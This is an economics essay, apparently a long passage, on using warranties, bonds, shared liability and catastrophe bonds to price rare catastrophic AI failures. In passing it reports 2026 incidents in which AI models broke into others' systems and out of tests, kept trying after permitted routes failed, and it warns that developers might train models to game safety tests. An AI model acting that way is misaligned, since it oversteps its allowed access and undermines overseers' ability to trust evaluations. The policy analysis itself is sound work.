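Economists explain warranties in three ways, and a single warranty can fit all of them. The simplest is that a warranty insures the buyer. A manufacturer that sells a million washing machines can spread the risk of breakdowns across all of them, which someone who buys only one can't do. The manufacturer repairs the machines that break and adds the average repair cost per machine to the price.

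A warranty also gives the seller a reason to prevent failures, since the seller has to pay for them. George Priest, a law professor at Yale, argued in 1981 that warranties assign each loss to whichever party, seller or buyer, can prevent or insure against it more cheaply. For example, a manufacturer covers the motor, which only it can improve, but excludes damage from overloading, which the owner can avoid.

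A warranty can also signal quality because, as Michael Spence showed in 1977, it costs less to a seller whose product seldom fails. Sanford Grossman extended the idea in 1981. If the best seller offers a full warranty, buyers assume that products without one are worse. The best of the remaining sellers then gains by offering a warranty too, and this repeats until buyers can safely assume that a seller offering none has the worst product.

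The signal is the most promising of the three for rare AI failures, because buyers who can't observe a disposition that has not yet shown itself can still see whether the seller will risk money on its absence.

### A $50 million promise

Suppose, for now, that buyers of Systems A and B would suffer the damage from a failure, and that each seller promises to pay its buyers $50 million if its system fails. System A has a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing each year, so the promise costs its seller an average of $25,000 a year. For System B, which has a 1 in 200 chance, the average is $250,000.

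If buyers pay an extra $100,000 a year for a system with this warranty, A's seller would gain $75,000 by offering it and B's seller would lose $150,000. Only A's seller offers the warranty, so buyers can tell the systems apart without testing either. The signal works for any extra payment between $25,000 and $250,000. Below that range neither seller offers the warranty, and above it both do.

But helping buyers recognise A doesn't necessarily persuade a developer to build it. B still earns $2 million a year more, and A's seller has gained only $75,000. The table shows the developer's yearly gain, in millions of dollars, compared with selling A without a warranty. It covers a $50 million warranty and a $1 billion one, for which buyers pay an extra $3 million.

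| What the developer sells | $50 million warranty | $1 billion warranty |
|---|---|---|
| A with the warranty | 0.075 | 2.5 |
| B with the warranty | 1.85 | 0 |
| B without the warranty | 2 | 2 |

The developer switches to A only with the larger warranty. Buyers who expected to bear the whole $1 billion loss would have good reason to pay the extra $3 million, because replacing an unwarranted B with a warranted A saves them an average of $5 million a year. A warranty can change the developer's choice only if the promised payment exceeds about $444 million, the same amount an uninsured developer must stand to lose before it picks A.

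### How the signal breaks

The argument depends on sellers knowing which system they have. A developer that thinks A and B equally likely expects the $50 million promise to cost $137,500 a year. If buyers pay an extra $200,000, every such developer offers the warranty, and if they pay $100,000, none does, so buyers learn nothing in either case. Overconfidence is worse because it can mislead buyers. If B's developer believes its chance of failure is 1 in 5,000, it expects to pay only $10,000 a year and offers the warranty at either price.

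A seller that couldn't pay its claims in full can also offer a generous warranty. Suppose B's developer has only $5 million. If B fails, the developer can lose at most $5 million on its $50 million promise. That averages $25,000 a year, the same as the promise costs a rich developer selling A. Buyers would have to study each seller's accounts before they could learn anything from its warranty.

Russell Cooper and Thomas Ross showed in 1985 that when both buyer and seller can prevent a failure, the best warranty covers only part of the loss, because each is careless when the other bears all of it. Suppose a company using B could halve the chance of a $50 million loss by spending $50,000 a year on closer supervision. That would prevent $125,000 of expected loss a year, but under a full warranty the seller would get all of that saving. The company will pay for supervision only if it bears more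 than 40% of the loss, so the warranty must cover less than $30 million. That gives the seller less reason to be careful than a full warranty would.

The two sides must also agree in advance on what counts as a failure. This is easy for a washing machine that won't spin, but it would have been much harder for the Anthropic break-ins, where the model had instructions to attack. If a customer had set up a similar exercise, the seller could have argued that its product did what the customer asked. A warranty against "unsafe behaviour" would invite that dispute, while a precise list of failures would probably omit new kinds of failure.

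The most serious weakness of a warranty is that it pays only the buyer, even when strangers are harmed. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's models broke in. According to CSIS, Hugging Face asked for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million of computing power to help defend the wider community, and OpenAI had not agreed. If the $1 billion loss falls on outsiders, buyers have no reason of their own to pay extra for a warranty, so both the extra payment and the signal disappear.

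A seller can protect outsiders indirectly by indemnifying its customers for whatever they owe those outsiders. AI developers already offer this kind of indemnity for one type of claim.

### What AI vendors promise now

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers receive its models "as is", with no warranty that the output is accurate or complete. The terms limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and rule out compensation for lost profits or data. These limits apply even to claims of negligence or strict product liability, as far as the law allows.

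OpenAI promises slightly more in the May 2025 version of its services agreement. Its own 12-month cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and the company warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. B might fail and still satisfy that warranty, unless the documentation ruled out the failing behaviour.

Both companies are much more generous about intellectual property. If someone sues a customer claiming that a model's output infringes a copyright, they will generally defend the customer and pay any judgment, and their liability caps don't apply. The protection has conditions. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), for example, a customer loses it by switching off the relevant safety features or if it should have known that the output was infringing. CSIS finds that Microsoft and Google offer similar indemnities, and that none of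 the four companies' indemnities covers bodily injury, defamation, cyberattacks or harm from an AI system acting on its own.

Priest's theory fits the copyright promise well. The developer chose the training data and can filter the output, while a customer can seldom check either. The same reasoning would make the developer responsible for the model's rarely expressed dispositions, because the developer can retrain the model and its customers usually can't. Developers probably treat copyright claims differently because these are common enough to budget for and customers were already worried about them.

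OpenAI's terms put much of the risk from AI agents on the customer. The service terms, which OpenAI updated on November 13, make customers responsible for supervising its agents and for the actions those agents take on their behalf. Under the services agreement, customers must also indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to their applications, and the liability cap doesn't limit that obligation.

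A clause like that could change which system a developer chooses. Suppose B fails inside a deployer's application, and the victims win $1 billion from the developer. If a court enforces the indemnity and the deployer can pay $600 million, the developer bears only $400 million, which is too little to make it choose A.

Insurance may not help the deployer either. Trout and colleagues recommend an exclusion for failures of another company's model, and a deployer whose policy contains it would have no cover for the kind of failure it is least able to prevent.

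Smaller vendors seem to promise even less. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports data from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts. Only 17% of the AI contracts in its sample warranted that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of contracts for online software in general. About 88% capped the vendor's liability, and 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims.

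If Grossman's argument held in this market, buyers would take a missing warranty as a bad sign and vendors would compete to offer warranties. That hasn't happened, likely for several reasons. Vendors may not know how often their systems fail in unusual situations. Buyers have little choice because only a handful of companies sell the most capable models. CSIS reports that even large companies accept liability terms from these vendors that they would refuse from any other supplier.

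Vendors argue that AI is too unpredictable for rigid warranties. This is a weak objection to a warranty that pays out after a failure, since light bulbs also fail unpredictably and their makers still guarantee them. But bulb makers know how often their bulbs fail, and nobody knows B's failure rate. Mack suggests non-cash remedies, such as a duty to retrain the model. Retraining would do little for a customer who had already lost $1 billion, but it would protect everyone else using the same model.

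### Guarantees for what buyers can measure

Some companies guarantee their AI products, usually against frequent failures. Intercom sells Fin, an AI agent that answers customer service questions. According to Intercom's *What is the Fin Guarantee?*, new customers who are dissatisfied within 90 days can get back up to $1 million of what they spent on Fin. The company will also pay $1 million to certain large customers if Fin resolves fewer than 65% of their conversations.

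This is a good signal of ordinary performance, because a weak product would miss the target within weeks and cost Intercom a lot of money. It would be a poor signal for B. A customer with 250,000 conversations a month would have about 750,000 in 90 days. If B caused a disaster once in 200 million conversations, the chance of seeing one in that time would be about 0.4%.

This type of guarantee could even favour B. Suppose A gives up on hard tasks sooner than B does, so A completes 64% of its jobs and B completes 66%. A seller that owes $1 million whenever the rate falls below 65% would have to pay out on A but not on B. The models in the 2026 break-ins caused trouble partly because they kept trying after the permitted routes had failed, and a guarantee based only on completed tasks rewards some of that persistence. A better guarantee would also count the jobs in which the system stopped when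 it should have.

Other vendors back their warranties with insurance. Barker uses AI to value luxury goods used as loan collateral. If a valuation is wrong, Barker pays the lender the difference, and Munich Re covers that warranty. Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* describes a similar product, which pays when an AI system misses a threshold set in the vendor's contract. One vendor used it to reassure a client who doubted the accuracy of its contract-review tool. Mosaic, a Bermuda insurer, has joined Munich Re to offer up to €15 million of cover with automatic triggers, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses*.

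An insurer's backing protects buyers when the seller can't pay. Armilla's *AI Insurance* presents this backing as a benefit for young companies, which can offer a guarantee without funding it from their own small balance sheets. However, the warranty was a signal because the seller's own money was at stake. If an insurer charges both sellers the same $206,250 a year (the average expected loss plus a 50% loading) to back the $50 million promise, the promise costs A's seller as much as B's. Buyers learn about an insured system from its warranty only if the insurer tested the system and set the premium accordingly.

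Insurers have little reason to look for rare failures when they sell this cover. In *aiSure*, Munich Re recommends its product for "high frequency, low severity events" and contrasts it with traditional policies against catastrophic loss. Warranties therefore seem useful for failures that customers can already notice and measure, but much less useful for the failures of System B.

### Bonds

Performance bonds can protect people who never bought the product, because the company posts the money with a government or other third party. Builders post bonds to guarantee that they will finish a job, and mining and oil companies post them to guarantee that they will clean up a site.

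A company can post a cash bond by depositing the full amount, or it can buy a surety bond. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025), an American budget watchdog, describes a surety bond as a contract with an outside company, the surety, which takes on the debt if the oil or gas operator doesn't pay. Unlike an insurer, a surety can normally demand its money back from the company whose debt it paid.

Environmental economists have proposed a more ambitious kind of bond, the environmental assurance bond. Charles Perrings in 1989, and Robert Costanza and Perrings in 1990, suggested that a company starting a risky activity with poorly understood effects should deposit enough to cover the worst damage that experts think plausible. The authority would refund the money, with interest, as the company showed that the damage had not happened or would be smaller than feared. The main attraction is that the company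 bears the cost of uncertainty until it produces evidence, so it has a reason to do the research.

### What happened in Texas

Oil and gas wells provide the best evidence on whether bonds change companies' behavior. A company must plug a well that stops producing, because an unplugged well can leak methane and pollute groundwater. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A small company with no other assets can avoid paying by going bankrupt.

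In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas producers to have financial backing for these costs, which many of them obtained from private sureties. The rule applied to each company from its next annual licence renewal. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the state's records to compare companies before and after the rule applied to them. The state had assigned the renewal months, so companies couldn't choose when they became subject to the rule, and there is no sign that they tried.

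The premiums reflected each driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Small drillers' violations of water protection rules fell noticeably, while those of large drillers hardly changed. Large drillers already had enough money to lose before the law, so it gave them little new reason to be careful.

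Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks its cost to society may have exceeded its benefits. The results are strong evidence that bonds can shift production to companies with better records as well as make companies more careful. They suggest that a bond might push out AI developers that depend on not having to pay for harm.

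Later research is less encouraging. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found that American companies often transfer wells that earn little money, and that these wells are especially likely to go to companies with lower revenue. After a transfer, a well produces about as much as similar wells, but its owner is less likely to plug it. States require bonds, but the University of Michigan's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* reports that the amounts are often too low to make companies plug their wells.

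According to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026), the minimum bond for all of an operator's wells on federal land in one state is $500,000. At typical costs, that would plug only 3 to 25 wells. The government may ask for more from an operator with a history of violations, which is a form of experience rating.

The comparison with wells is also limited. Every well will eventually need plugging, so a bond roughly equal to the plugging cost gives the operator a strong reason to do the work, but B's $1 billion failure will probably never happen while its developer is in business.

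### Why cash bonds are a poor fit for rare harm

Suppose the government requires every developer to deposit $1 billion, which it loses if its system causes a disaster. At an 8% cost of capital, the deposit costs a developer $80 million a year whether it chooses A or B. On average, the developer would forfeit $5 million a year with B and $0.5 million with A, a difference of $4.5 million. That is enough to make it choose A, but the deposit costs almost $18 for each dollar of incentive.

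A smaller bond costs the same per dollar of incentive. That cost is the yearly cost of capital divided by the difference between the two failure probabilities, here 8% / 0.45%, or about $17.80. A bond of $444 million, the smallest that would make the developer choose A, would still cost about $36 million a year. If the account paid the developer 4% interest, the cost would halve but still be far too high for most products.

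Insurers and sureties need much less capital than developers would need for separate deposits, because the same money can cover many companies. If 100 developers each deposited $1 billion, they would tie up $100 billion. A surety with $5 billion could pay for five failures in one year. If all 100 developers ran B and their failures were independent, the chance of a sixth failure that year would be about 1 in 80,000. At 8%, the surety's capital would cost each developer $4 million a year, compared with $80 million for a separate deposit. The saving would vanish if one flaw could make many systems fail together.

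A surety that stands to lose money when a developer fails has to estimate how likely that is, so its fee works like an insurance premium. The main difference from insurance is that the surety can reclaim its payment from the developer, so the developer's own assets are still at stake. The table compares full insurance with a $1 billion surety bond and assumes that the surety can recover everything the developer owns.

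| Developer's assets | Full insurance, one price for A and B | Surety bond, one fee for A and B | Surety bond, separate fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | Picks B | Picks B | Picks A |
| $600 million | Picks B | Picks A | Picks A |

A surety bond restores the richer developer's fear of losing its own money, which full insurance at a single price removed. For the developer with $200 million, the fee still has to differ between A and B. With a 50% loading, the surety would charge it $0.6 million a year for A and $6 million for B, since $800 million of the loss would fall on the surety. Setting different fees depends on the same imperfect tests that insurers use. Sureties may also ask for collateral if they doubt a developer could repay them, which would bring back much of the cost of a cash bond.

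### Who decides when the developer has failed

Companies find ways to avoid plugging oil wells, even though an inspector can see whether they have done it. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) describes companies that keep a trickle of oil flowing because the rules don't require them to plug a producing well. Advocates and industry analysts have heard claims that some companies report the bare minimum of production to avoid the cost of plugging.

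The trigger for an AI bond would be harder to write. If the developer forfeited its money only after a court had found it responsible for serious harm, victims might wait years. A quicker trigger, such as any unauthorised entry into someone else's computers, would have applied to all four companies whose models broke out of tests in 2026. But forfeiting $1 billion for access to several hundred rows of data would be grossly disproportionate.

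A heavy penalty for small incidents would also discourage developers from looking for them. Anthropic discovered its first three break-ins by searching its own records, and a large bond might have made it less willing to look. A sensible rule would scale the amount forfeited to the harm and reduce it sharply for developers that report their own incidents.

The authority may also be biased, since it gains from finding a breach if it keeps the money and may overlook one if it wants the AI industry to thrive. An independent panel that paid the money to victims would at least have no financial interest in the verdict. In 1993, Jason Shogren, Joseph Herriges and Ramu Govindasamy identified moral hazard, companies' shortage of cash, and legal restrictions on contracts as limits of environmental bonds, and all three would affect an AI bond too.

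### When the developer gets its money back

Years without a disaster can't justify releasing an AI bond, because ten of them barely change the odds that a system is A. Withdrawing the model from sale doesn't justify it either, since flaws an agent has written into software may surface years later. A $1 billion cash bond held for two years of sales and ten years afterwards would cost $960 million in capital charges, nearly as much as the disaster it was meant to cover.

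Developers also replace their models every few months, and a separate bond for each would soon tie up many billions. A single bond covering everything a developer has released, like the statewide bond for oil wells, would be more practical. The developer would have to refill it after a forfeiture to keep the remaining models covered.

Costanza and Perrings would let evidence decide when a bond is returned, which could turn the cost of a cash bond into an incentive to choose the safer system, A. Suppose the authority returns the $1 billion for any year in which a system passes a test that is right 80% of the time. A would fail one year in five and cost its developer an average of $16 million a year. B would fail four years in five and cost $64 million. The $48 million difference far exceeds B's $2 million advantage. Counting only the cost of the deposit, a test that was right just over 51%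 of the time would be enough to make the developer choose A, while the insurance premiums in the earlier example required a test that was right about 77% of the time.

But this is a poor way to use a weak test. The developer of A would pay $16 million a year because of the test's mistakes, which could force a worthwhile product off the market. With so much money at stake, developers would also be tempted to train their models to pass the test without making them safer.

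### Bonds for AI developers

Performance bonds have received little attention in the debate over AI developers, where the main proposals rely on insurance, liability or licensed verifiers. Trout and colleagues mention catastrophe bonds, a different instrument in which investors put up the money and lose it if a disaster happens.

A bond would suit AI better if it guaranteed a duty that comes up every year. Suppose a developer posts $20 million and forfeits it if auditors catch it skipping an agreed set of safety tests, which they would do 20% of the time. Skipping the tests would then cost the developer an average of $4 million a year, while holding the bond costs $1.6 million. Each dollar of incentive costs 40 cents, compared with almost $18 for a cash bond against the disaster itself. The same approach could cover keeping records of what agents do, reporting known incidents promptly and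 fixing a dangerous disposition within a set time of discovery.

As with plugging a well, somebody can check whether the developer has met these duties while it is still in business. But a developer could run token tests, much as an oil company keeps a token flow of oil to put off plugging a well, so the auditors would have to judge the quality of the testing. And the known tests required by a bond would not reveal a disposition that nobody had thought to test for.

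According to Resources Radio's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans?*, one lesson from research by Armitage and colleagues is that companies should provide adequate bonds from the very start of a well's life. For AI, that would mean posting the bond before testing begins, since the 2026 break-ins happened during tests. The bond would also have to stay with the model. Otherwise a developer could sell an ageing system to a company with few assets, which would have much less reason to keep fixing it.

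## Catastrophes too large for private insurance

Insurance, warranties and bonds work only if somebody can pay the claims. A $1 billion loss exceeds the limit of any specialist AI policy on sale, yet it is small beside the disasters that worry many AI researchers. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) suggests that AI could do more damage than Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, or the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

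### How much insurers can carry

Trout's $20 billion limit for one company is based on the company holding several policies, because the largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, pay out at most a few billion dollars. Weil puts the limit closer to $10 billion in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview published by Filan.

American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus, meaning assets beyond what they expect to owe, of about $1.1 trillion. This surplus also backs all their other promises, on homes, cars and factories, which Trout estimates at $30 trillion to $45 trillion. A $1 trillion AI disaster would use up nearly all of the surplus and leave other customers with little protection.

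Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cope with catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain. They think governments would have to provide most of the cover for anything much larger.

### One failure, thousands of claims

An insurer can run out of money even if each customer's loss is modest, because many AI customers rely on the same few models and could file claims at the same time. Insurers call this accumulation risk. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

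Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is below 1 in 500, so $200 million is nearly always enough. If all 1,000 use the same model and a single flaw would make them all fail together, the expected payout is still $100 million a year, but in any given year the insurer pays either nothing or $10 billion.

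Keeping $10 billion available costs $800,000 a year per customer at an 8% cost of capital, while keeping $200 million available costs $16,000. The expected loss is $100,000 per customer in both cases.

An insurer that added this cost to premiums would encourage deployers to spread across different models, which would make a simultaneous failure less damaging. But the charge depends on how popular a model is, not on how it behaves. If most deployers used System A and only a few used System B, A would be more expensive to insure.

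Shared models are only one source of the problem. A widely used tool could have a security hole, like the one researchers found in Salesforce's AI agents, which could have leaked customers' data. A court ruling could widen liability for every developer at once. Changes in the law widened liability in the 1980s, when parts of the American liability insurance market nearly collapsed. Large numbers of agents could also trigger failures in one another, just as trading programs have caused sudden market crashes. Trout and colleagues believe no more than 50 people in the world study these multi-agent failures full-time.

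Some features of the AI industry may make failures less correlated. Each major developer runs several kinds of model, most companies that build on them keep a backup from another supplier, and developers patch flaws quickly. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in 2025, the company reversed it within about a week. Trout and colleagues know of no shared failure that has yet caused a catastrophic loss.

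### When the worst case dominates the average

Large losses are rarer than small ones, but the expected loss depends on how much rarer they are. The table shows two invented possibilities for one AI system, one where a loss ten times larger is ten times rarer and one where it is only five times rarer. Expected losses are in millions of dollars a year.

| Size of loss | Yearly chance if ten times rarer | Expected loss | Yearly chance if five times rarer | Expected loss |
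|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 200 | 5 | 1 in 200 | 5 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 20,000 | 5 | 1 in 5,000 | 20 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 200,000 | 5 | 1 in 25,000 | 40 |
| All four | | 20 | | 75 |

If each tenfold larger loss is only five times rarer, the trillion-dollar disaster accounts for more than half of the expected loss. Adding a row for a $10 trillion disaster would raise the expected loss by $80 million a year. An insurer that paid at most $20 billion for any one event would expect to pay $19.8 million a year, about a quarter of the total for the four rows. If each tenfold larger loss is ten times rarer, the insurer would expect to pay $11.1 million a year, a little over half of the total.

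Claims records can't show which column is closer to the truth, because even with the more dangerous pattern, 100 developers running this system for ten years would together have only about a 4% chance of seeing the trillion-dollar loss. AI may also follow neither pattern.

### Why an insurer that would be ruined charges too little

Suppose System B also has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and System A has a 1 in 200,000 chance. Choosing A over B reduces expected harm from this disaster alone by $4.5 million a year.

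An insurer with $10 billion of capital can't lose more than $10 billion, even if its policies cover more. It expects to lose $0.5 million a year by covering B and $0.05 million by covering A, so competition would push the difference in price towards $0.45 million. A developer with $10 billion of its own and no insurance would also save $0.45 million a year by choosing A. Neither company has a financial reason to consider losses above $10 billion, because it wouldn't bear them.

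The difference would exceed the $2 million that B earns only if the party that paid had more than $44 billion to lose. Even a $20 billion policy with a 50% loading would cost only $1.35 million a year more for B than for A.

Regulators make insurers hold capital against the claims they may have to pay, so a sound insurer wouldn't sell a $100 billion policy. It would sell a smaller one, and nobody would price the remaining risk. Reinsurers can raise the limit, but they have limits too. Some developers now have more to lose than any insurer would cover. Anthropic, for example, holds $131 billion, more than six times Trout's estimate of the largest cover available.

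More capital wouldn't help with some harms. Weil describes some as "practically non-compensable", including human extinction and disasters so disruptive that the courts stop working. A developer wouldn't have to pay a judgment if nobody were left to sue it or no court could hear the case, so its expected liability for those harms is zero.

### Six ways to charge for the rest

Scholars have proposed several ways to charge for losses beyond private insurance, and the United States already uses two of them for other dangers.

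| Remedy | Who pays | When | Does the cost differ between A and B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style liability | The operator's insurer, then all operators | Premiums every year, the rest after an accident | Mainly in the insured layer |
| Terrorism-style backstop | Insurers, then the government | After a disaster | Yes, but by less than with insurance alone |
| Shared residual liability | The developer, then its rivals | After a disaster | Mainly through pressure from rivals |
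| Catastrophe bonds | The developer pays investors, who bear the loss | A coupon every year | Only if a safety index can tell them apart |
| State indemnity | Developers pay the government | Before each training run | Not if the fee depends only on computing power |
| Near-miss punitive damages | The developer that had the near miss | After the near miss | Yes, if juries or records reveal the difference |

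### Nuclear power

In the 1950s American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers were reluctant to cover them. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which requires reactor owners to insure themselves and limits what they can owe the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how it now works:

1. Each plant site carries $500 million of private liability insurance, the most that insurers offer.
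2. If an accident does more damage, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This brings the total to $15.5 billion.
3. A 5% surcharge on those payments can raise the total to about $16.3 billion, where the industry's liability ends. Congress would decide whether and how to pay for anything more.

After a severe release of radiation, reactor owners must give up most of their legal defences, which makes it easier for victims to get paid. When the Three Mile Island reactor partly melted down in 1979, insurance adjusters advanced money to evacuated families. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, some recipients returned what they hadn't spent. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million, and no accident has used up the insured layer.

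The average nuclear site paid about $1.5 million for $500 million of cover in 2025, or 0.3% of the sum insured. Trout expects insurers to charge AI developers 6% to 10% for catastrophe cover, so copying the nuclear scheme wouldn't make AI cover nearly as cheap.

Operators of safe and dangerous reactors pay the same amount into the shared layer. Suppose 20 AI developers joined a similar scheme, and B caused a $1 billion loss. The insurer would pay the first $500 million, and the developers would split the rest equally, paying $25 million each. Choosing A over B would save a developer an average of only $112,500 a year in the shared layer, but would save the other 19 a total of $2.1 million a year. The insured layer gives the developer a much stronger incentive because, with a 50% loading and accurate pricing, A's premium would be about $3.4 million a year lower than B's, enough to make the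 developer choose A.

Sharing the cost of accidents encourages companies to watch one another. American nuclear operators run the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants for safety and spreads good practice. Trout describes a case in which a utility ignored the institute's warnings. The institute then took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

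Critics call the liability cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Liability for a similar accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion. If such an accident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening at a site each year, the $42 billion above the cap would represent about $4.2 million of expected harm a year, nearly three times the site's insurance premium.

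Supporters reply that victims are guaranteed money, probably sooner than they would get it through ordinary lawsuits, and that taxpayers have paid little. Trout and colleagues add that the scheme has earned the government a modest profit. That profit is weak evidence that the scheme charges enough, since a government covering B would also have a 95% chance of going ten years without paying anything.

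The shared layer ties up no capital until an accident happens, which makes it far cheaper than cash bonds. But it depends on the other operators being able to pay then. Reactors can keep selling electricity, and the law limits each one's payments to $24.7 million a year, so the full charge would take more than six years to collect. An AI catastrophe might scare customers and investors away from every developer at once. There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than reactors. Five developers would each have to owe $3 billion to match the shared nuclear layer.

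### Terrorism

When insurers withdrew from terrorism cover after September 11, 2001, major construction projects stopped because their lenders required it, and airlines struggled to get the cover they needed to fly. In 2002, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover and commits the federal government to paying part of their losses.

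Under the terms that Congress set in 2019, an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines of business. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's further losses, provided that the industry's total losses exceed $200 million. The programme does not cover losses above $100 billion a year. The government charges insurers nothing in advance but can recover some of what it pays through a later surcharge on commercial policies.

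The House voted in June to extend the federal terrorism insurance programme through 2034 (Hemenway 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The Senate passed its version without objection on September 28 (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Both versions would extend the programme for seven years, but they set different thresholds (Rosanes 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

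Trout and colleagues call the programme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. A similar backstop for AI could change which system a developer picks. Suppose an insurer covers the full $1 billion loss and the government pays 80% of everything above $100 million. The insurer would lose at most $280 million. With a 50% loading, B's premium would exceed A's by $1.9 million a year instead of $6.75 million. That is just below the $2 million that B earns, so the developer would choose B even if the insurer could tell the systems apart perfectly.

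The government could solve this by charging for the backstop. If it charged the expected cost of its $720 million share, B's developer would pay $3.6 million a year and A's would pay $0.36 million. Including the difference in premiums, A would cost $5.1 million a year less to cover than B. But the government would have to tell the systems apart or use the insurer's rating.

A government that refuses to create a backstop still bears risk, because after a disaster it would be under pressure to help victims and perhaps rescue the companies involved. Companies that expect this have less reason to be careful. Trout and colleagues therefore think a government should promise support in advance and ask for something in return, such as premiums, better security or more openness. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of whether models help people build weapons, which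 no private tester could produce.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that a government backstop like the one for terrorism insurance could cover more of the worst AI losses than any other arrangement. It also argues that this option has the least political support in the near term, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments and insurers to agree on one. Congress created the terrorism programme only after the September 11 attacks.

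### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes that if one frontier AI developer causes a catastrophe it can't fully pay for, all the others should pay the remainder. When an insurer fails, American states similarly make its competitors contribute to its unpaid claims. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated from factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

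The developer that caused the disaster would usually have to exhaust its own money first, so the plan would do little to change its incentives. A developer with $200 million still saves only $0.9 million a year by choosing A, so it prefers B, but its rivals now have a reason to object to that choice.

If there are four other developers, each would owe $200 million after B's $1 billion loss. Together they would save an average of $3.6 million a year if the developer switched to A, and the developer needs only another $1.1 million a year to make switching worthwhile. They could pay it to switch, or refuse to share safety tools unless it did. With 99 others, each would save only about $36,000 a year and would probably wait for somebody else to act. Shared liability therefore suits a small group of frontier developers better than the thousands of companies that use their models.

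The plan also assumes that rivals can find out which system a developer runs. Rivals know the technology better than any insurer or government inspector, but developers guard their models closely. Friedman suggests developers might agree on outside audits and common safety practices, and that the law could exempt such agreements from antitrust rules. He also expects developers to form mutual insurers to cover their new risk, as large American law firms have done.

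The proposed formula doesn't distinguish A from B, because two systems can use the same computing power and earn similar revenue but behave very differently in rare situations. It also affects only what a developer pays when somebody else fails. Including test results would make the formula more useful, though those results would have the same weaknesses as the tests insurers rely on.

Friedman is unsure that a developer should always go bankrupt before its rivals pay. The developer might be close to an important safety discovery, or less careful companies might buy its models and hire its staff. He suggests that its rivals could lend it the money instead. The developer would still be in debt, but its owners would have less to fear than from bankruptcy.

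### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already sell some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes the same for AI. A separate company would hold the investors' money in safe assets and release it to pay for the damage if a defined AI disaster happened. Until then, the AI developer would pay the investors a yearly return, called a coupon.

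The coupon equals the expected loss plus a multiple of it that rewards investors for the risk. Reti and Weil assume that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year on average and want a multiple of 4 to 6:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

They think five leading developers might each pay about $10 million a year. The $50 million total would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of bonds. Regulation and growing confidence might increase this to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

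Investors in a catastrophe bond put up the money in advance, so payment to victims doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent. But investors can lose only what they put in, so a $500 million bond pays the same amount after a $1 billion disaster as after a $1 trillion one, and its price doesn't reflect the difference between them. Tying up the money also makes the cover expensive, as with a cash bond. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

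The multiple could make bonds a strong incentive to choose A if investors could tell the systems apart. On a $100 million bond with a multiple of 5, the coupon would be $3 million a year for B and $0.3 million for A. The $2.7 million difference exceeds B's advantage, even though the bond covers only a tenth of the $1 billion loss. If investors instead assumed a 2% expected loss for every AI system, both developers would pay $12 million a year.

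Reti and Weil propose that an independent Catastrophic Risk Index rate each developer's safety, and that developers with worse ratings pay a higher coupon. On a $100 million bond, the rating would have to change the coupon by more than two percentage points to make the developer choose A. The index would have to rate models as well as companies. An index based only on company practices would have given Anthropic's two versions of Mythos 5 the same score.

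The hardest part may be deciding when the bond pays:

- A court award would link the payment to actual harm but, as with a performance bond, could take years.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would allow fast payment but might not match the damage. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* finds that nobody has agreed on a suitable measure. A developer might withdraw a faulty model, for example, when customers had lost very little.
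- Paying when AI losses across the industry pass a set total would avoid disputes about which company was to blame. It would also make one developer's bond depend on its rivals' failures, so A's developer and B's would face the same trigger.

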